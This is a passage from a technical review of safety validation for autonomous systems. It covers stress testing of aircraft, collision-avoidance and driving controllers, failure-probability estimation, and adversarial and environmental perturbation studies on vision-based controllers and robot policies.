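With two options, δ is always either +δmax or −δmax. The threshold for this controller is between 0.027 and 0.028, but random perturbations caused no failure even at 0.035.

As with any falsification, the result at 0.027 does not prove safety. The table also shows that the search can miss the most likely sequence. The sets of three and six options both include +0.035 and −0.035, so those searches could also have found the 21-step sequence, but they returned sequences with much lower likelihoods.

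The 21-step sequence forced the aircraft off the taxiway by making it swing, which pushing left at every step had failed to do. The aircraft first drifted 4.7 metres to the right, then turned back, crossed the centreline with a heading error of over 20° and ran off the left side of the taxiway.

To find out what had caused the network's errors, Julian and colleagues converted the perturbed images back into camera images. Many camera images shrink to the same 8 × 16 image, so they changed only the brightness of the original camera image. The lines along the taxiway's edges had faded and were hard to make out. The aircraft had also crossed the centreline in a gap between two dashes, where perturbations of the same size moved the rudder command further than before. The researchers then repeated the learner's choices from other starting points along the taxiway. Only the runs in which the aircraft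 crossed between dashes reached the taxiway's edge.

That last experiment connects a pixel attack to something on the ground. Faded edge lines also occur on real taxiways, but the study doesn't show whether worn paint alone would make the aircraft leave the taxiway. The search evaluates whole runs, but each disturbance is still a local perturbation. Julian and colleagues leave large skid marks, reflective puddles, a second camera on the left wing, and tests on a real aircraft to future work.

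### What the likelihood score measures

For the taxiing aircraft, p(a) is a normal distribution over δ with its peak at zero. Julian and colleagues chose it to make small changes more likely than large ones and did not fit it to camera data. The density depends only on the largest change to any pixel, so it is the same for Marabou's pattern as for harmless static of the same size.

The log-likelihood also depends on the number of steps in a sequence. In the table, the sequence at δmax = 0.040 has the highest log-likelihood, although its perturbations are the strongest, because it has only 11 steps. The printed values match a standard deviation of 0.01 with δ measured in multiples of that standard deviation. If δ is instead measured on the scale from 0 to 1, as in the study's formula for p(a), every density becomes 100 times larger and each step adds 4.6 to the log-likelihood. The 26-step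 sequence at δmax = 0.028 then has a log-likelihood of −6 and the 11-step sequence has −47, which reverses their order in the table.

A probability density has a unit, so a product of 11 densities can't be compared directly with a product of 26. Dividing each density by the density of an undisturbed step removes the unit. After this correction, the sequences score −88 and −102, and the shorter one is again more likely. Log-likelihoods of runs with different lengths are therefore hard to interpret unless the tester has made a similar correction.

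Assuming that steps are independent causes a larger error when a disturbance lasts for many steps. Suppose the sun dazzles the camera in one run out of 100, for 20 frames in a row. If the model treats the frames as independent and gives each dazzled frame a probability of 0.01, the episode gets a probability of 10⁻⁴⁰ instead of 10⁻². A learner with this reward will avoid the steady disturbances that do the most damage in many closed loops. The general form of Lee and colleagues' method can correct this error because it lets the density depend on the simulator's state. If the state records that the sun is already in the lens, the model can give the next dazzled frame a probability close to 1.

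### Aircraft, ships and other traffic

In other studies the disturbance is an event in the world, such as the movement of a pedestrian or another vehicle. Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of ACAS X, a system that uses radar measurements instead of images and tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. The learner chose how the pilots would change their speed, climb rate and turn rate, and a statistical model based on radar recordings of US airspace gave the probabilities of these changes. The simulated pilots obeyed each alert five seconds after it was issued. A test counted as a failure if two aircraft came within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

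The search found such a failure in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft and in 25 of 100 between three. Random simulation found none with the same computing time. In one case, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds between the alert and the pilot's response, so the aircraft that was supposed to climb away from the other started its climb from below it. An engineer can see this failure in the flight paths without reconstructing images.

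Because the collision-avoidance software did not expose its internal state, the learner chose seeds for the simulator's random number generator rather than the manoeuvres themselves. The same seeds always produce the same run, so the learner could return to a promising point by replaying them.

Physically possible movements can still be implausible. In some encounters, a pilot in level flight suddenly accelerated towards the other aircraft as the two were about to pass. Lee and colleagues consider this even rarer than their model predicts, because real pilots receive an earlier warning about nearby traffic, which the simulator did not include.

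Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026), in *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, attribute implausible ship movement to the kind of action the learner can take. In earlier work, the learner set another ship's accelerations at short, regular intervals, which could produce jerky tracks and ships that kept steering at their target. Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues have the learner choose waypoints instead. A ship gets a new waypoint only when it reaches the previous one, and every waypoint must bring it closer to its destination.

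The first version of this method used one adversarial ship and found only near-collisions. The 2026 version controls several ships, and Sitorus and colleagues report that it finds realistic scenarios that lead to collisions. The trained learner remained effective when they replaced the collision-avoidance system with another version. But ordinary ships don't cooperate against another ship, so a scenario can be very unlikely even if each ship's track looks normal.

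The same problem arises in driving. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2021) describes searches that penalise adversarial drivers for breaking traffic rules. The penalty removes many absurd failures but also some real ones, because some drivers do run red lights. A probability model could include such drivers and give their behaviour a low probability.

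### Estimating how often failures occur

Corso and colleagues distinguish three tasks: finding a failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability P that a run fails. Estimating P from N random runs gives a relative error of about 1/√(NP), so a relative error of 10% requires around 100/P runs.

Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, show how much computing it can take to measure a low failure rate by simulation. One of their test problems is a simulated moon lander with noisy readings of its position and orientation, which misses its landing pad in about 5.6 of every 10 million runs. They simulated two billion runs to measure this rate, which took 520 days of computing. Even an estimate with an error of 10% would have required about 180 million runs.

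Drawing from another distribution q and weighting each failure by p/q, as with fixed settings, is called importance sampling. In the ideal case, q contains only failures, in proportion to their probability:

q(x) = p(x)/P if x leads to a failure, and 0 otherwise.

Every weight would then equal P, and a single run would give the exact answer. Nobody can construct this q without already knowing P and all the failures, so methods approximate it. If the approximation leaves out one kind of failure, the estimate will be too low, and the sampled runs will not show the error.

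A learner that looks for the single most likely failure can miss other failures. One of the systems Delecki and colleagues study is a balanced pendulum, which can fall to the left or to the right, and an optimiser tends to find only one of these failures. They instead train a diffusion model to generate disturbance sequences. The method starts with random sequences, keeps those that come closest to failure, trains the model on them and uses it to generate new ones. It repeats this until enough of the sequences fail.

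*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) compares both methods on the planner of a commercial self-driving truck. In the simulation, a car cuts in front of the truck, and the disturbance is an error in the car's perceived position. The error along the road has a standard deviation of 1 metre plus 2% of the distance.

| Method | Runs | Collisions | Average log-probability |
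|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 2,000 | 0% | – |
| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 94.6% | −2,870 |
| Diffusion model | 300 | 3.1% | −1,491 |

The planner was harder to make crash than those in earlier studies. A simple model of driver behaviour, which researchers often use as a stand-in, crashed in 40.1% of runs with random noise. The truck had no collisions in 2,000 runs, so its true collision rate under this noise is below 0.15% with 95% confidence. The other two percentages don't estimate this rate, because both methods favour disturbances that lead to collisions.

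Adaptive stress testing produced far more collisions, but they all followed a similar pattern and required noise that was much less likely. Some of that noise was unnecessary, because errors to the left caused the collisions but the learner also added errors to the right beforehand. The diffusion model's failures were more varied, and their noise was about as likely as ordinary random noise. Each failure cost about 52 cents of computing to find, compared with 2 cents for adaptive stress testing.

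This disturbance replaces the output of the truck's perception system rather than changing pixels or the scene, so it could represent the effect of glare, a dirty lens or a badly trained network. The search doesn't show which scene would cause such an error, or whether any scene would.

Warner and colleagues treat their noise model as the worst that a sensor specification allows, and argue that a truck with better sensors should be at least as safe. They compare the sizes of errors, but timing matters too. A sensor that always places the car 1 metre off in the same direction along the road could meet the limit on size and still cause failures that independent noise almost never causes.

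Other methods try to run fewer simulations by predicting their outcomes. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2023) fits a statistical model to the runs so far and uses it for all three tasks. *Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation* (2025) describes a model that predicts the failure probability from the starting state and is updated as test results arrive. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (Dietrich and Krasowski, 2026) derives error bounds for importance sampling that hold for a finite number of runs, and describes whole sets of failures instead of single runs.

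A bound of this kind covers sampling error, but not errors in p or changes to the system after the test. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) points out that failure-rate estimates for automated vehicles often assume a constant failure probability and independent events. A software update can break the first assumption by changing the failure probability.

### Whether to fix the likeliest failure first

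Ranking failures by likelihood is better than ranking them by ρ for preventing accidents, because it puts unlikely failures, such as the oncoming driver's last-second swerve, near the bottom of the list.

But the most likely single sequence may not belong to the most likely kind of failure. Suppose one kind can happen in only one way, with a probability of one in a million. Another can happen in 10,000 slightly different ways, each with a probability of one in ten million. Adaptive stress testing would return the first, although the second is 1,000 times as likely. The total probability of each kind is what matters, and a method that samples many failures can estimate it.

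The disturbance model can also rank sequences in the wrong order of likelihood. Among the ACAS X encounters for which Lee and colleagues report a probability density, the one with the highest density involves an aircraft that turns while climbing at more than 80 feet per second, a kind of manoeuvre they call operationally very rare.

The harm a failure causes matters as well as how often it occurs. In the truck simulations, severe collisions were less likely than minor ones, so ranking by likelihood alone would favour the minor ones. Some collisions also don't reveal a fault that can be repaired in the planner. Of the nine collisions that the diffusion model found, four could have been avoided only by braking harder than the truck can.

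Fixing one failure can make a controller perform worse in other ways. ACAS X could guard against sudden manoeuvres by warning pilots earlier, but it would then issue more unnecessary alerts on ordinary flights. *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers* (2025), which uses generated failures to improve a driving planner, similarly counts late arrivals as well as collisions, because a car could avoid crashing by never setting off.

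The ACAS X developers did not prioritize faults by likelihood alone. The search found encounters in which three aircraft sent each other conflicting messages and all received the same instruction, so they converged without separating vertically. Lee and colleagues describe this fault as very rare but important. The developers already knew of it, and the teams behind ACAS X and its predecessor were both working on it. Designers can correct a fault in message coordination, unlike a pilot's decision to climb suddenly.

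The exact sequence that the learner found for the taxiing aircraft will practically never occur, because Marabou's pixel patterns don't arise by chance. But gaps between centreline dashes occur all along the taxiway, so an engineer could reasonably start by adding training images from the gaps, regardless of the sequence's log-likelihood.

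## Experiments that set local against meaningful perturbations

To learn whether pixel patterns or weather changes do more damage, a researcher has to apply both to the same controller and measure the harm in the same way. Separate searches on different systems can't settle the question. A few experiments make the direct comparison, with game-playing networks and with a miniature car. Others keep the kind of disturbance fixed and compare two measures of harm: how often the network errs and how often the run fails.

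### A model in which every observation can be false

Reinforcement learning usually models a task as a Markov decision process, with states s, actions a, a probability p(s′|s, a) for each possible next state, and a reward R at every step. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) extends this to the state-adversarial Markov decision process, in which an adversary replaces the true state s with a false observation ν(s). The controller chooses its action based on ν(s), but the next state still depends on s. In the paper's example, a car with a slightly wrong GPS reading plans a route that would be safe from the reported position and drives into a wall.

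A set B(s) limits the adversary by listing the observations that it may substitute for s, usually ones close to s. For a fixed policy π, the total reward under the worst adversary satisfies

V(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a|ŝ) Σₛ′ p(s′|s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)],

where γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The false observation ŝ affects only the choice of action. Zhang and colleagues prove that anyone who starts with an arbitrary guess for V and applies the right-hand side repeatedly will approach the solution.

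Finding a good policy is harder than evaluating one. In a small example with three states, the policy that is best without an adversary gets no reward when an adversary is present, while a policy that acts at random gets some. There may also be no policy that is best in every state, because protecting one state can reduce the reward in another.

They do prove a limit on the damage. The worst adversary can lower the total reward by at most

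α · max over s and ŝ in B(s) of D(π(·|s), π(·|ŝ)), with α = 2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] · max|R|.

D is the total variation distance, the largest change the false observation makes to the probability of any set of actions. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between −1 and 1, α is about 19,800. But total rewards then lie between −100 and 100, so no loss can exceed 200. The limit is therefore informative only if no false observation changes these probabilities by more than about one percentage point.

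It is mainly useful as a motivation for training. For networks that rate every action and take the highest-rated one, Zhang and colleagues add a penalty to the training loss. The penalty is large if some observation in B(s) makes the network rate another action above the best one, and it stops falling once the best action's rating is higher by a set margin. They tested their training methods in ten environments, from Atari games to simulated control tasks, and report much better robustness to strong attacks. An earlier attempt that only trained on attacked frames had raised the Pong score under attack from −21 to −5, on a scale from −21 to 21.

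The definition allows B(s) to contain every image of the same scene in different light, not only small pixel changes. A low sun would then be a permitted perturbation, since it changes what the camera records without moving the vehicle. But training has to find or bound the worst case in B(s). Software can do this for bounded pixel changes, but nobody has a comparable method for weather.

### Brightness and blur against an optimised attack

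Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, tested local and meaningful perturbations on networks that play five Atari games. The local perturbation was an optimised attack that searches for the smallest pixel change that makes the network choose a different action. It requires access to the network and a new calculation for each frame. The meaningful perturbations were six image corruptions: changed brightness and contrast, blur, compression artefacts, a slight rotation, a shift of a pixel or two, and a slightly changed perspective. The tester only has to choose a setting for these and apply it to every frame.

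Korkmaz measures harm by the impact,

I = (undisturbed score − disturbed score) / (undisturbed score − lowest possible score),

which is 0 if the disturbance has no effect and 1 if the network does as badly as the game allows. To measure how different a disturbed frame looks, Korkmaz uses a perceptual distance called LPIPS. It feeds both frames to an image-recognition network and compares the network's internal activations at several layers, because differences in these activations match human judgements of similarity better than pixel differences do.

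The table gives the average impact over ten runs, with the perceptual distance in parentheses.

| Game | Optimised attack | Brightness and contrast | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|
| BankHeist | 0.982 (0.066) | 0.966 (0.031) | 0.998 (0.040) |
| JamesBond | 0.451 (0.262) | 0.913 (0.011) | 0.865 (0.012) |
| Pong | 0.995 (0.613) | 1.000 (0.219) | 0.996 (0.014) |
| Riverraid | 0.928 (0.271) | 0.951 (0.215) | 0.968 (0.042) |
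| TimePilot | 0.567 (0.134) | 0.663 (0.105) | 0.624 (0.044) |

In JamesBond, changing the brightness and contrast had twice the impact of the optimised attack at a twenty-fourth of the distance from the original frame. The figures imply an undisturbed score of about 520, which fell to 285 under the attack and to 45 with the altered brightness and contrast. Shifting the picture by one pixel had an impact of 0.865. JamesBond is the extreme case, though, and in the other four games the attack and the brightness change differed in impact by less than 0.1. The difference in distance is more consistent. Both corruptions in the table stayed closer to the original frame than the attack did in all five games, whereas blur, which is not in the table, did so in only three.

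This is good evidence that a tester can ruin these controllers' performance without knowledge of the network. It is weaker evidence that corruptions are more dangerous than pixel attacks of the same size, because the result depends on how size is measured. The attack keeps the pixel change small, not the perceptual distance. In JamesBond, the corruption multiplies each pixel value by 0.9 and adds 20, so a black pixel changes by 8% of the 0 to 255 scale. A limit of 3% per pixel would have excluded this corruption.

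The attack may also be weak. It makes the network take a different action, but not necessarily a harmful one, so a better attack could well have an impact above 0.451 in JamesBond.

Korkmaz describes the corruptions as visually imperceptible, but this seems doubtful for some games. In Riverraid, the formula multiplies each pixel value by 2.4 and subtracts 275. If the software clips the result to the usual range, everything darker than 115 turns black and everything brighter than 221 turns white. The settings also differ between games, presumably because someone chose them for their effect. If so, the corruptions are less independent of the network than they seem.

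The perceptual distance comes from a neural network that recognises photographs, so it may not reflect how different two blocky game frames look to a player.

Some of the damage may not be due to misperception. Korkmaz rotated the Pong frames by 3°, which shifts the ball by almost 4 pixels relative to the paddle when they are 70 pixels apart. A network that locates both objects perfectly in the rotated frame would still put the paddle in the wrong place.

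These corruptions are applied to finished game frames. Researchers have also injected such corruptions into the camera images of a full-size car. But a game has no sun or physical camera, so it cannot be used to test the effects of a lower sun or a displaced camera.

### What adversarial training does to other disturbances

Korkmaz then tested adversarially trained networks. Some were trained with the method of Zhang and colleagues, and others with RADIAL, which computes the highest and lowest rating each action could get under any pixel change within the bound and penalises overlaps between these ranges.

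Adversarial training did not look harmful with the settings of the first experiment. Most corruptions ruined the performance of all the networks in BankHeist and Pong, which left little room for differences between them. The largest difference favoured adversarial training. In BankHeist, blur had an impact of 0.003 on the network trained by the method of Zhang and colleagues, compared with 0.983 on the one with ordinary training.

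The evidence against adversarial training comes from a further experiment, in which Korkmaz varied the strength of compression artefacts and of changes in brightness, rotation and contrast. The adversarially trained networks did worse than the ordinary ones over a wide range of strengths. Adding between 3.1 and 20 to every pixel value had an impact close to 1 on an adversarially trained network and almost none on an ordinary one.

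An addition of 3.1 is only 1.2% of the scale from 0 to 255. A network that withstood every change of up to 3% per pixel would also withstand this one, so either the training used a smaller bound or it fell short of its aim. Either way, adversarial training doesn't guarantee robustness. A pixel bound allows proofs, but they don't cover disturbances outside the bound.

Korkmaz offers an explanation based on spatial frequency. Gradual changes across a picture, such as a gradient in the sky, have low frequencies, and fine detail has high ones. The optimised attack adds fine detail, while the change of brightness and contrast acts on the low frequencies. Training against fine detail may therefore make a network more sensitive to other changes. This agrees with Kireev and colleagues' finding that adversarial training lowered the accuracy of image classifiers in fog and under contrast changes. The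 explanation fits the rotation results less well, because Korkmaz classes rotation as a high-frequency change.

If robustness to false observations doesn't carry over to a changed world, a trainer could change the world instead. Schott, Hajri and Lamprier (2021), in *Improving Robustness of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, start from the same kind of gradient calculation as a pixel attack. They apply it to the critic, a second network that estimates the total future reward V(x) from an observation x, and compute

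x′ = x − ε∇V/‖∇V‖,

a nearby observation with a lower estimate. They don't show x′ to the controller in place of x. They set the simulator to a state in which x′ is the correct observation and let the run continue from there, so the controller has to deal with a harder situation and not with a false report of an easy one.

Schott and colleagues chose the critic because an attack on the controller's own output may only cause a poor action in a state where the choice of action matters little. A lower V means a worse expected outcome for the rest of the run. They report that this training improved robustness more than altering observations or training a second learner to disturb the environment.

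The method needs observations that correspond directly to quantities in the simulator. For camera images, someone would have to find a scene that produces the altered image. Zeng and colleagues searched for such scenes to match pixel attacks on image classifiers, but the classifiers rarely made the same mistake on the scenes the search found.

### Stop signs that a detector misses

Researchers have designed many printed patterns that hide objects from a driving system's detector. A pattern on a stop sign is an environment perturbation, but its designers usually evaluate it like a local one, by the share of single frames in which the detector fails. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) tested whether such patterns make a car drive past the stop line.

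They combined three published attacks with four detectors, choosing the most effective attack for each, and printed the signs at full size. They put each sign beside a real road and filmed the approach with a phone, from 45 metres away to 4 metres. Earlier studies had moved the camera straight towards the sign, which a car doesn't do. They divided the distance into nine stretches and measured how often the detector found the sign in each.

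The driving took place in a simulator, where the car had an object tracker, a route planner from the driving system Baidu Apollo and standard controllers for steering and speed. For each frame, the software took the sign's true position and deleted it with the probability measured on the road at that distance. There were ten runs each at 25, 30 and 35 miles per hour.

None of the five attacks caused a violation, although the best one made its detector miss the sign in 71.2% of frames, averaged over the nine stretches. Two others reached about 53%, one 41% and one 5.2%.

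The contrast is less surprising given how the 71.2% was calculated. It counts frames from beyond 20 metres as successes for the attack, although the detector, YOLOv2, never found the sign at that distance even without a pattern. By the same calculation, the ordinary sign has a "success rate" of 66.4%, so the pattern added about five percentage points. Between 10 and 20 metres, the detector found the altered sign slightly more often than the ordinary one.

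The other detectors detected signs better, so their results are explained by what happens after detection. Braking at 6 metres per second squared, a car needs about 10 metres to stop from 25 miles per hour, 15 metres from 30 and 20 metres from 35. Misses within this distance don't affect whether the car stops in time, because it has either already begun to brake or can no longer stop in time. Earlier misses don't matter either if the detector finds the sign before the car reaches that distance.

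The tracker also makes isolated misses harmless, because it remembers objects between frames. With Baidu Apollo's settings, it starts a track after four detections in a row and deletes it only after six misses in a row. At 30 miles per hour, one of the attacks on the detector YOLOv3 lowered the detection rate between 15 and 20 metres from 100% to 90.4%. If misses are independent between frames, the chance that six given frames in a row are all misses is 0.096⁶, less than one in a million.

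Wang and colleagues simulate misses in different frames as independent, which probably makes the car look safer than it is. On a road, glare or an awkward viewing angle can spoil several frames in a row, and the tracker deletes a track only after consecutive misses. If a detector misses 60% of frames independently, the probability that it misses all of six given frames is 4.7%. But if the same 60% comes in long blocks, a run of six misses is almost certain to occur somewhere. Measuring the miss rate separately for each stretch captures only part of this effect.

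The small number of runs also limits the finding. With no violations in ten runs at one speed, the true violation rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence.

### Attacks designed with the car in mind

Wang and colleagues traced the zero for the printed patterns to how the patterns' designers had trained them, and then made two changes.

The designers had trained their patterns on signs of many sizes in the image, with every size equally common. On a real approach, a sign appears small in more frames than it appears large, because its apparent size s is inversely proportional to its distance. At constant speed, the number of frames in which it has roughly size s is proportional to 1/s², so it appears at a given size four times as often as at twice that size. The first change was to weight each size by its frequency on a real approach.

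The second was to train the pattern only for distances from where the detector first finds an ordinary sign down to the braking distance. Wang and colleagues call this the system-critical range.

| Detector | Version of the attack | Missed frames, all distances | Missed frames, critical range | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | Published | 71.2% | 33.1% | 0% at 25 mph |
| YOLOv2 | First change only | 74.2% | 54.7% | 90% at 25 mph |
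| YOLOv2 | Both changes | 87.8% | 84.6% | 100% at 25 mph |
| YOLOv3 | Published | 53.3% | 33.8% | 0% at 25 and 30 mph |
| YOLOv3 | Both changes | 70.4% | 65.6% | 40% at 25 mph, 100% at 30 mph |
| YOLOv5 | Published | 41.0% | 26.6% | 0% at 25, 30 and 35 mph |
| YOLOv5 | Both changes | 62.3% | 57.4% | 10% at 25 mph, 80% at 30 mph, 100% at 35 mph |

(The 10% for YOLOv5 required a further adjustment to the pattern. The table leaves out speeds at which the car did not reliably stop even for an ordinary sign.)

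Averaged over the six combinations of detector and speed, the violation rate rose from 0% to about 70%. The table is strong evidence against using the overall miss rate as a measure of danger. For YOLOv2, the first change raised the miss rate by only three percentage points, but the share of runs with violations rose from zero to nine in ten. The redesigned attack made YOLOv3 miss slightly fewer frames than the published attack made YOLOv2 miss, but only the redesigned attack caused violations.

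Miss rates in the critical range predict violations better, but still imperfectly. The same attack on YOLOv3 led to a 40% violation rate at a lower speed and 100% at a higher one. A slower car can respond later, when the sign is closer, appears larger and is harder to hide.

The published attack's original result of zero violations also depended on the car's configuration. Wang and colleagues tested YOLOv5 again at 35 miles per hour, varying the tracker's settings and the braking strength. The published attack caused violations in up to half of the runs with gentle braking of 3.4 metres per second squared, but in none with hard braking. Averaged over all settings, it caused violations in 18% of runs, compared with 98% for the redesigned attack. With gentle braking, the car needs about 36 metres to stop. YOLOv5 detects even an ordinary sign in only about a quarter of frames from that distance,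 so some of the violations might have occurred without any adversarial pattern.

The zero result also does not hold for pedestrians. When the simulated pedestrian wore a published pattern on a T-shirt, the car hit the pedestrian in 47% of runs on average, and the redesigned pattern raised this to 82%. Wang and colleagues' own pedestrian test therefore contradicts the general claim in their conclusion that representative earlier attacks cannot achieve any system-level effect.

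The study does establish that miss rates and violation counts cannot substitute for each other. Miss rates alone would have overstated the effect of the published attacks on stop signs. Those attacks caused no violations, but redesigned ones did, so the earlier result does not show that printed patterns are harmless. The redesigned attacks have not been tested on a moving car, though, and their designers had full access to the detector.

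### Black lines on a simulated road

A simple pattern can be enough to make a car fail. In *Simple Physical Adversarial Examples against End-to-End Autonomous Driving Models*, Boloor, He and colleagues (2019) painted black lines on the road in the CARLA simulator. They wanted marks that were easy to make, looked as harmless to a human driver as tyre marks, and caused a physical result such as a crash.

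The controllers were end-to-end networks, which turn the camera image directly into steering, throttle and brake commands, without a separate detector or tracker. One had learned by imitating human drivers and the other by reinforcement learning. Boloor and colleagues tried single lines at different positions and angles, and pairs of parallel lines with different gaps. Because these patterns had so few parameters, they could try the combinations one by one, without gradients or access to the network.

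To rank the patterns, they added up the steering angles over all the frames in which the lines were visible:

Σ steering(frame), from the first frame showing the lines to the last.

A large positive sum means that the car veers right, and a large negative sum means that it veers left. The sum suits a closed loop better than the largest error in any one frame does, because at constant speed the heading changes at each step roughly in proportion to the steering angle, so the sum approximates how far the car has turned. Errors that alternate between left and right cancel out in the sum, as their effects on the car's heading largely do on a road. Among 375 different pairs of lines tested in a right-hand corner, the patterns with the lowest sums looked very similar to those that caused the hardest collisions.

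The controllers were by far the most vulnerable in right turns. On straight roads and in left turns, the lines seldom took the car off the road or into an obstacle. Pairs of lines did more harm than single lines, and some patterns worked against both controllers. The patterns that worked best across different weather conditions were at angles between about 90° and 115°.

Boloor and colleagues then traced the network's strongest internal activations back to the pixels behind them to find the cause. In an ordinary right turn, the network responded mainly to the central double yellow line and steered right (+0.58). With the black lines on the road, it responded mainly to them and steered left (−0.18). The activations resembled those in an ordinary left turn, where the network followed the kerb (−0.24). They conclude that the network treated the lines as a kerb or barrier. The comparison uses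 one frame from each situation, so it suggests this explanation but doesn't prove it. A test like Chakraborty and Bansal's with a runway marking would be more convincing, for example one that moves the lines until they no longer resemble a kerb.

The results differ from those for the stop signs partly because the systems differ. The imitation-trained controller steers by the current image alone. It has no memory of where the road was in earlier frames, and no tracker or planner to correct a bad frame. The painted lines also stay in view for many frames.

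### A miniature car with false lane lines

None of these driving experiments includes both a pixel attack and a scene change on the same vehicle. Nguyen, Lee and Husain (2026), in *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, compared the two on a small robot car on an indoor track. They cite the finding of Wang and colleagues as a reason for using real hardware. A network uses the camera image to pick a target point on the track ahead, and a simple controller steers the car towards it at 1 to 2 metres per second. Each trial had five seconds of normal driving and then eight seconds of disturbance, with ten trials per disturbance.

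The local perturbations came from the fast gradient sign method and projected gradient descent, which repeats the gradient step several times and keeps the result within the bound. For the environment perturbation, a projector cast false lane lines on the floor where the car would be after five seconds.

| Disturbance | Average steering deviation |
|---|---|
| None | 0.018 |
| Fast gradient sign method | 0.272 |
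| Projected gradient descent | 0.419 |
| Projected lane lines | 0.274 |
| Delayed images | 0.067 |

The projected lines changed the steering as much as the fast gradient sign method did, even though this study allowed that method large pixel changes. The bound on each pixel's change was 1 in units of the network's normalised input, which corresponds to more than 22% of the brightness scale, over seven times the common bound of 3%. The lines are therefore a serious disturbance.

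The higher figure for projected gradient descent is difficult to interpret. The method began from a random perturbation within the bound and took ten steps of 0.01, which can move each value by at most 0.1, a tenth of the bound. If the random start used the full range, the network received mostly random noise rather than an optimised pattern. The calculation also overloaded the car's computer and cut the frame rate by 68.5%. The slow frame rate alone probably caused little of the deviation, since delaying the images cut the frame rate even further and barely affected the steering.

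The choice of measure matters more, because Nguyen and colleagues average the absolute steering deviation, which counts rapid swerving from side to side as much as a steady pull to one side. They observed oscillating steering under projected gradient descent, whereas lane lines that stay in one place may well pull the car steadily in one direction. They acknowledge that steering deviation is only a proxy, and they did not measure whether the car left its lane or hit anything.

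The car's response to the false lines is also not clearly an error. They looked like genuine lane markings, and a human driver who trusted them would have steered the same way.

### Noise in the places that matter to a rover

Sohail and colleagues (October 2026) did measure system-level failures. Their rover follows a track marked with coloured tape, and a run fails if the rover leaves the track. They added noise to up to ten small circular regions that together cover less than a tenth of the camera image. The perturbation is local in that few pixels change, although each may change a lot. The regions stay in the same place from frame to frame, so they resemble dirt on a lens more than a pattern recomputed for each image.

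The search decides where to put the noise using integrated gradients, an explanation method that estimates how much each pixel contributed to the network's output. Sohail and colleagues selected 51 varied images from a set of 16,048 and added up the pixel contributions over all of them to map the regions that usually influence the steering. The search places noise in these regions more often than elsewhere, and keeps the perturbations that best balance changing the steering a lot with altering few pixels.

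The search does not simulate any runs. The perturbations it found were replayed in a simulator afterwards to check whether the rover left the track. Each number is the median over repeated searches.

| Search | Perturbations that drove the rover off the track |
|---|---|
| Random placement, best results selected afterwards | 53.9% |
| Optimised on a single image | 50.0% |
| Optimised on all 51 images | 57.5% |
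| Optimised on all 51 images, guided by the map | 70.0% |

Using more images helped a little, though chance could explain the difference between 50.0% and 57.5%. The improvement from the map was statistically significant.

So local perturbations can cause system-level failures, and often do. This is consistent with the stop-sign study, because here the noise is present in every frame and the rover's network sends its commands straight to the wheels, with no tracker in between. But even with the map, three in ten perturbations did not make the rover fail. Some of these may have been small, since the search also rewards altering few pixels.

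They tried 60 of the perturbations on the real rover, and the simulator had missed a third of the failures. Almost half of the perturbations that left the simulated rover on the track drove the real one off. The shape of the track probably accounts for part of this, because the simulated track was a large oval with long straights, while the real one had tighter turns and less room to recover.

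## Perturbation benchmarks for robot manipulation policies

Many newer robot arms use a vision-language-action policy as their controller. This neural network receives camera images, a written instruction such as "put the bowl on the plate", and usually the arm's joint positions, and outputs movements. Some of these policies predict a chunk of movements at once, such as π0.5, which predicts 50 steps. An arm that takes 20 steps per second and executes all 50 before processing new images acts on the same images for 2.5 seconds.

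Researchers compare policies by their success rate, which is the share of runs in which the robot completes its task in time. Checking this in a simulator doesn't require defining the right movement at each moment, which would be difficult because there are many good ways to pick up a bowl. If researchers change the scene and repeat the runs, the drop in success rate measures the robustness of the whole system. This measure is coarser than the robustness value ρ, since a robot that drops the bowl just short of the plate scores the same as one that never moves.

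### Seven kinds of change

LIBERO is a collection of simulated household tasks on which many policies succeed more than 90% of the time. Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, took 40 of these tasks and changed them in seven ways:

- Camera: the fixed camera overlooking the table moves up to twice as far away, moves around the scene, or turns by 2° to 10°.
- Starting pose: the arm's joints begin in other positions.
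- Light: its colour and direction, the highlights and the shadows change.
- Background: walls, floor or table get new textures.
- Layout: extra objects appear, or the target object moves.
- Noise: blur or synthetic fog alters the finished image.
- Instruction: a language model rewrites the text.

Noise is an image corruption, and the starting pose is part of the initial state x(0). Changes to the camera, light, background and layout are environment perturbations. The table gives the success rates of six of the ten policies, in per cent.

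| Policy | Unchanged | Camera | Starting pose | Light | Background | Layout | Noise | Instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 1.1 | 4.1 | 4.4 | 25.3 | 31.6 | 19.3 | 26.8 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 85.8 | 92.4 | 77.1 | 76.7 | 81.5 |
| OpenVLA-OFT without wrist camera | 95.3 | 16.8 | 43.7 | 68.2 | 92.5 | 72.3 | 51.4 | 73.2 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 79.6 | 78.5 | 70.4 | 79.4 | 61.0 |
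| π0-fast | 85.5 | 66.4 | 24.8 | 73.0 | 67.7 | 70.3 | 75.8 | 63.3 |
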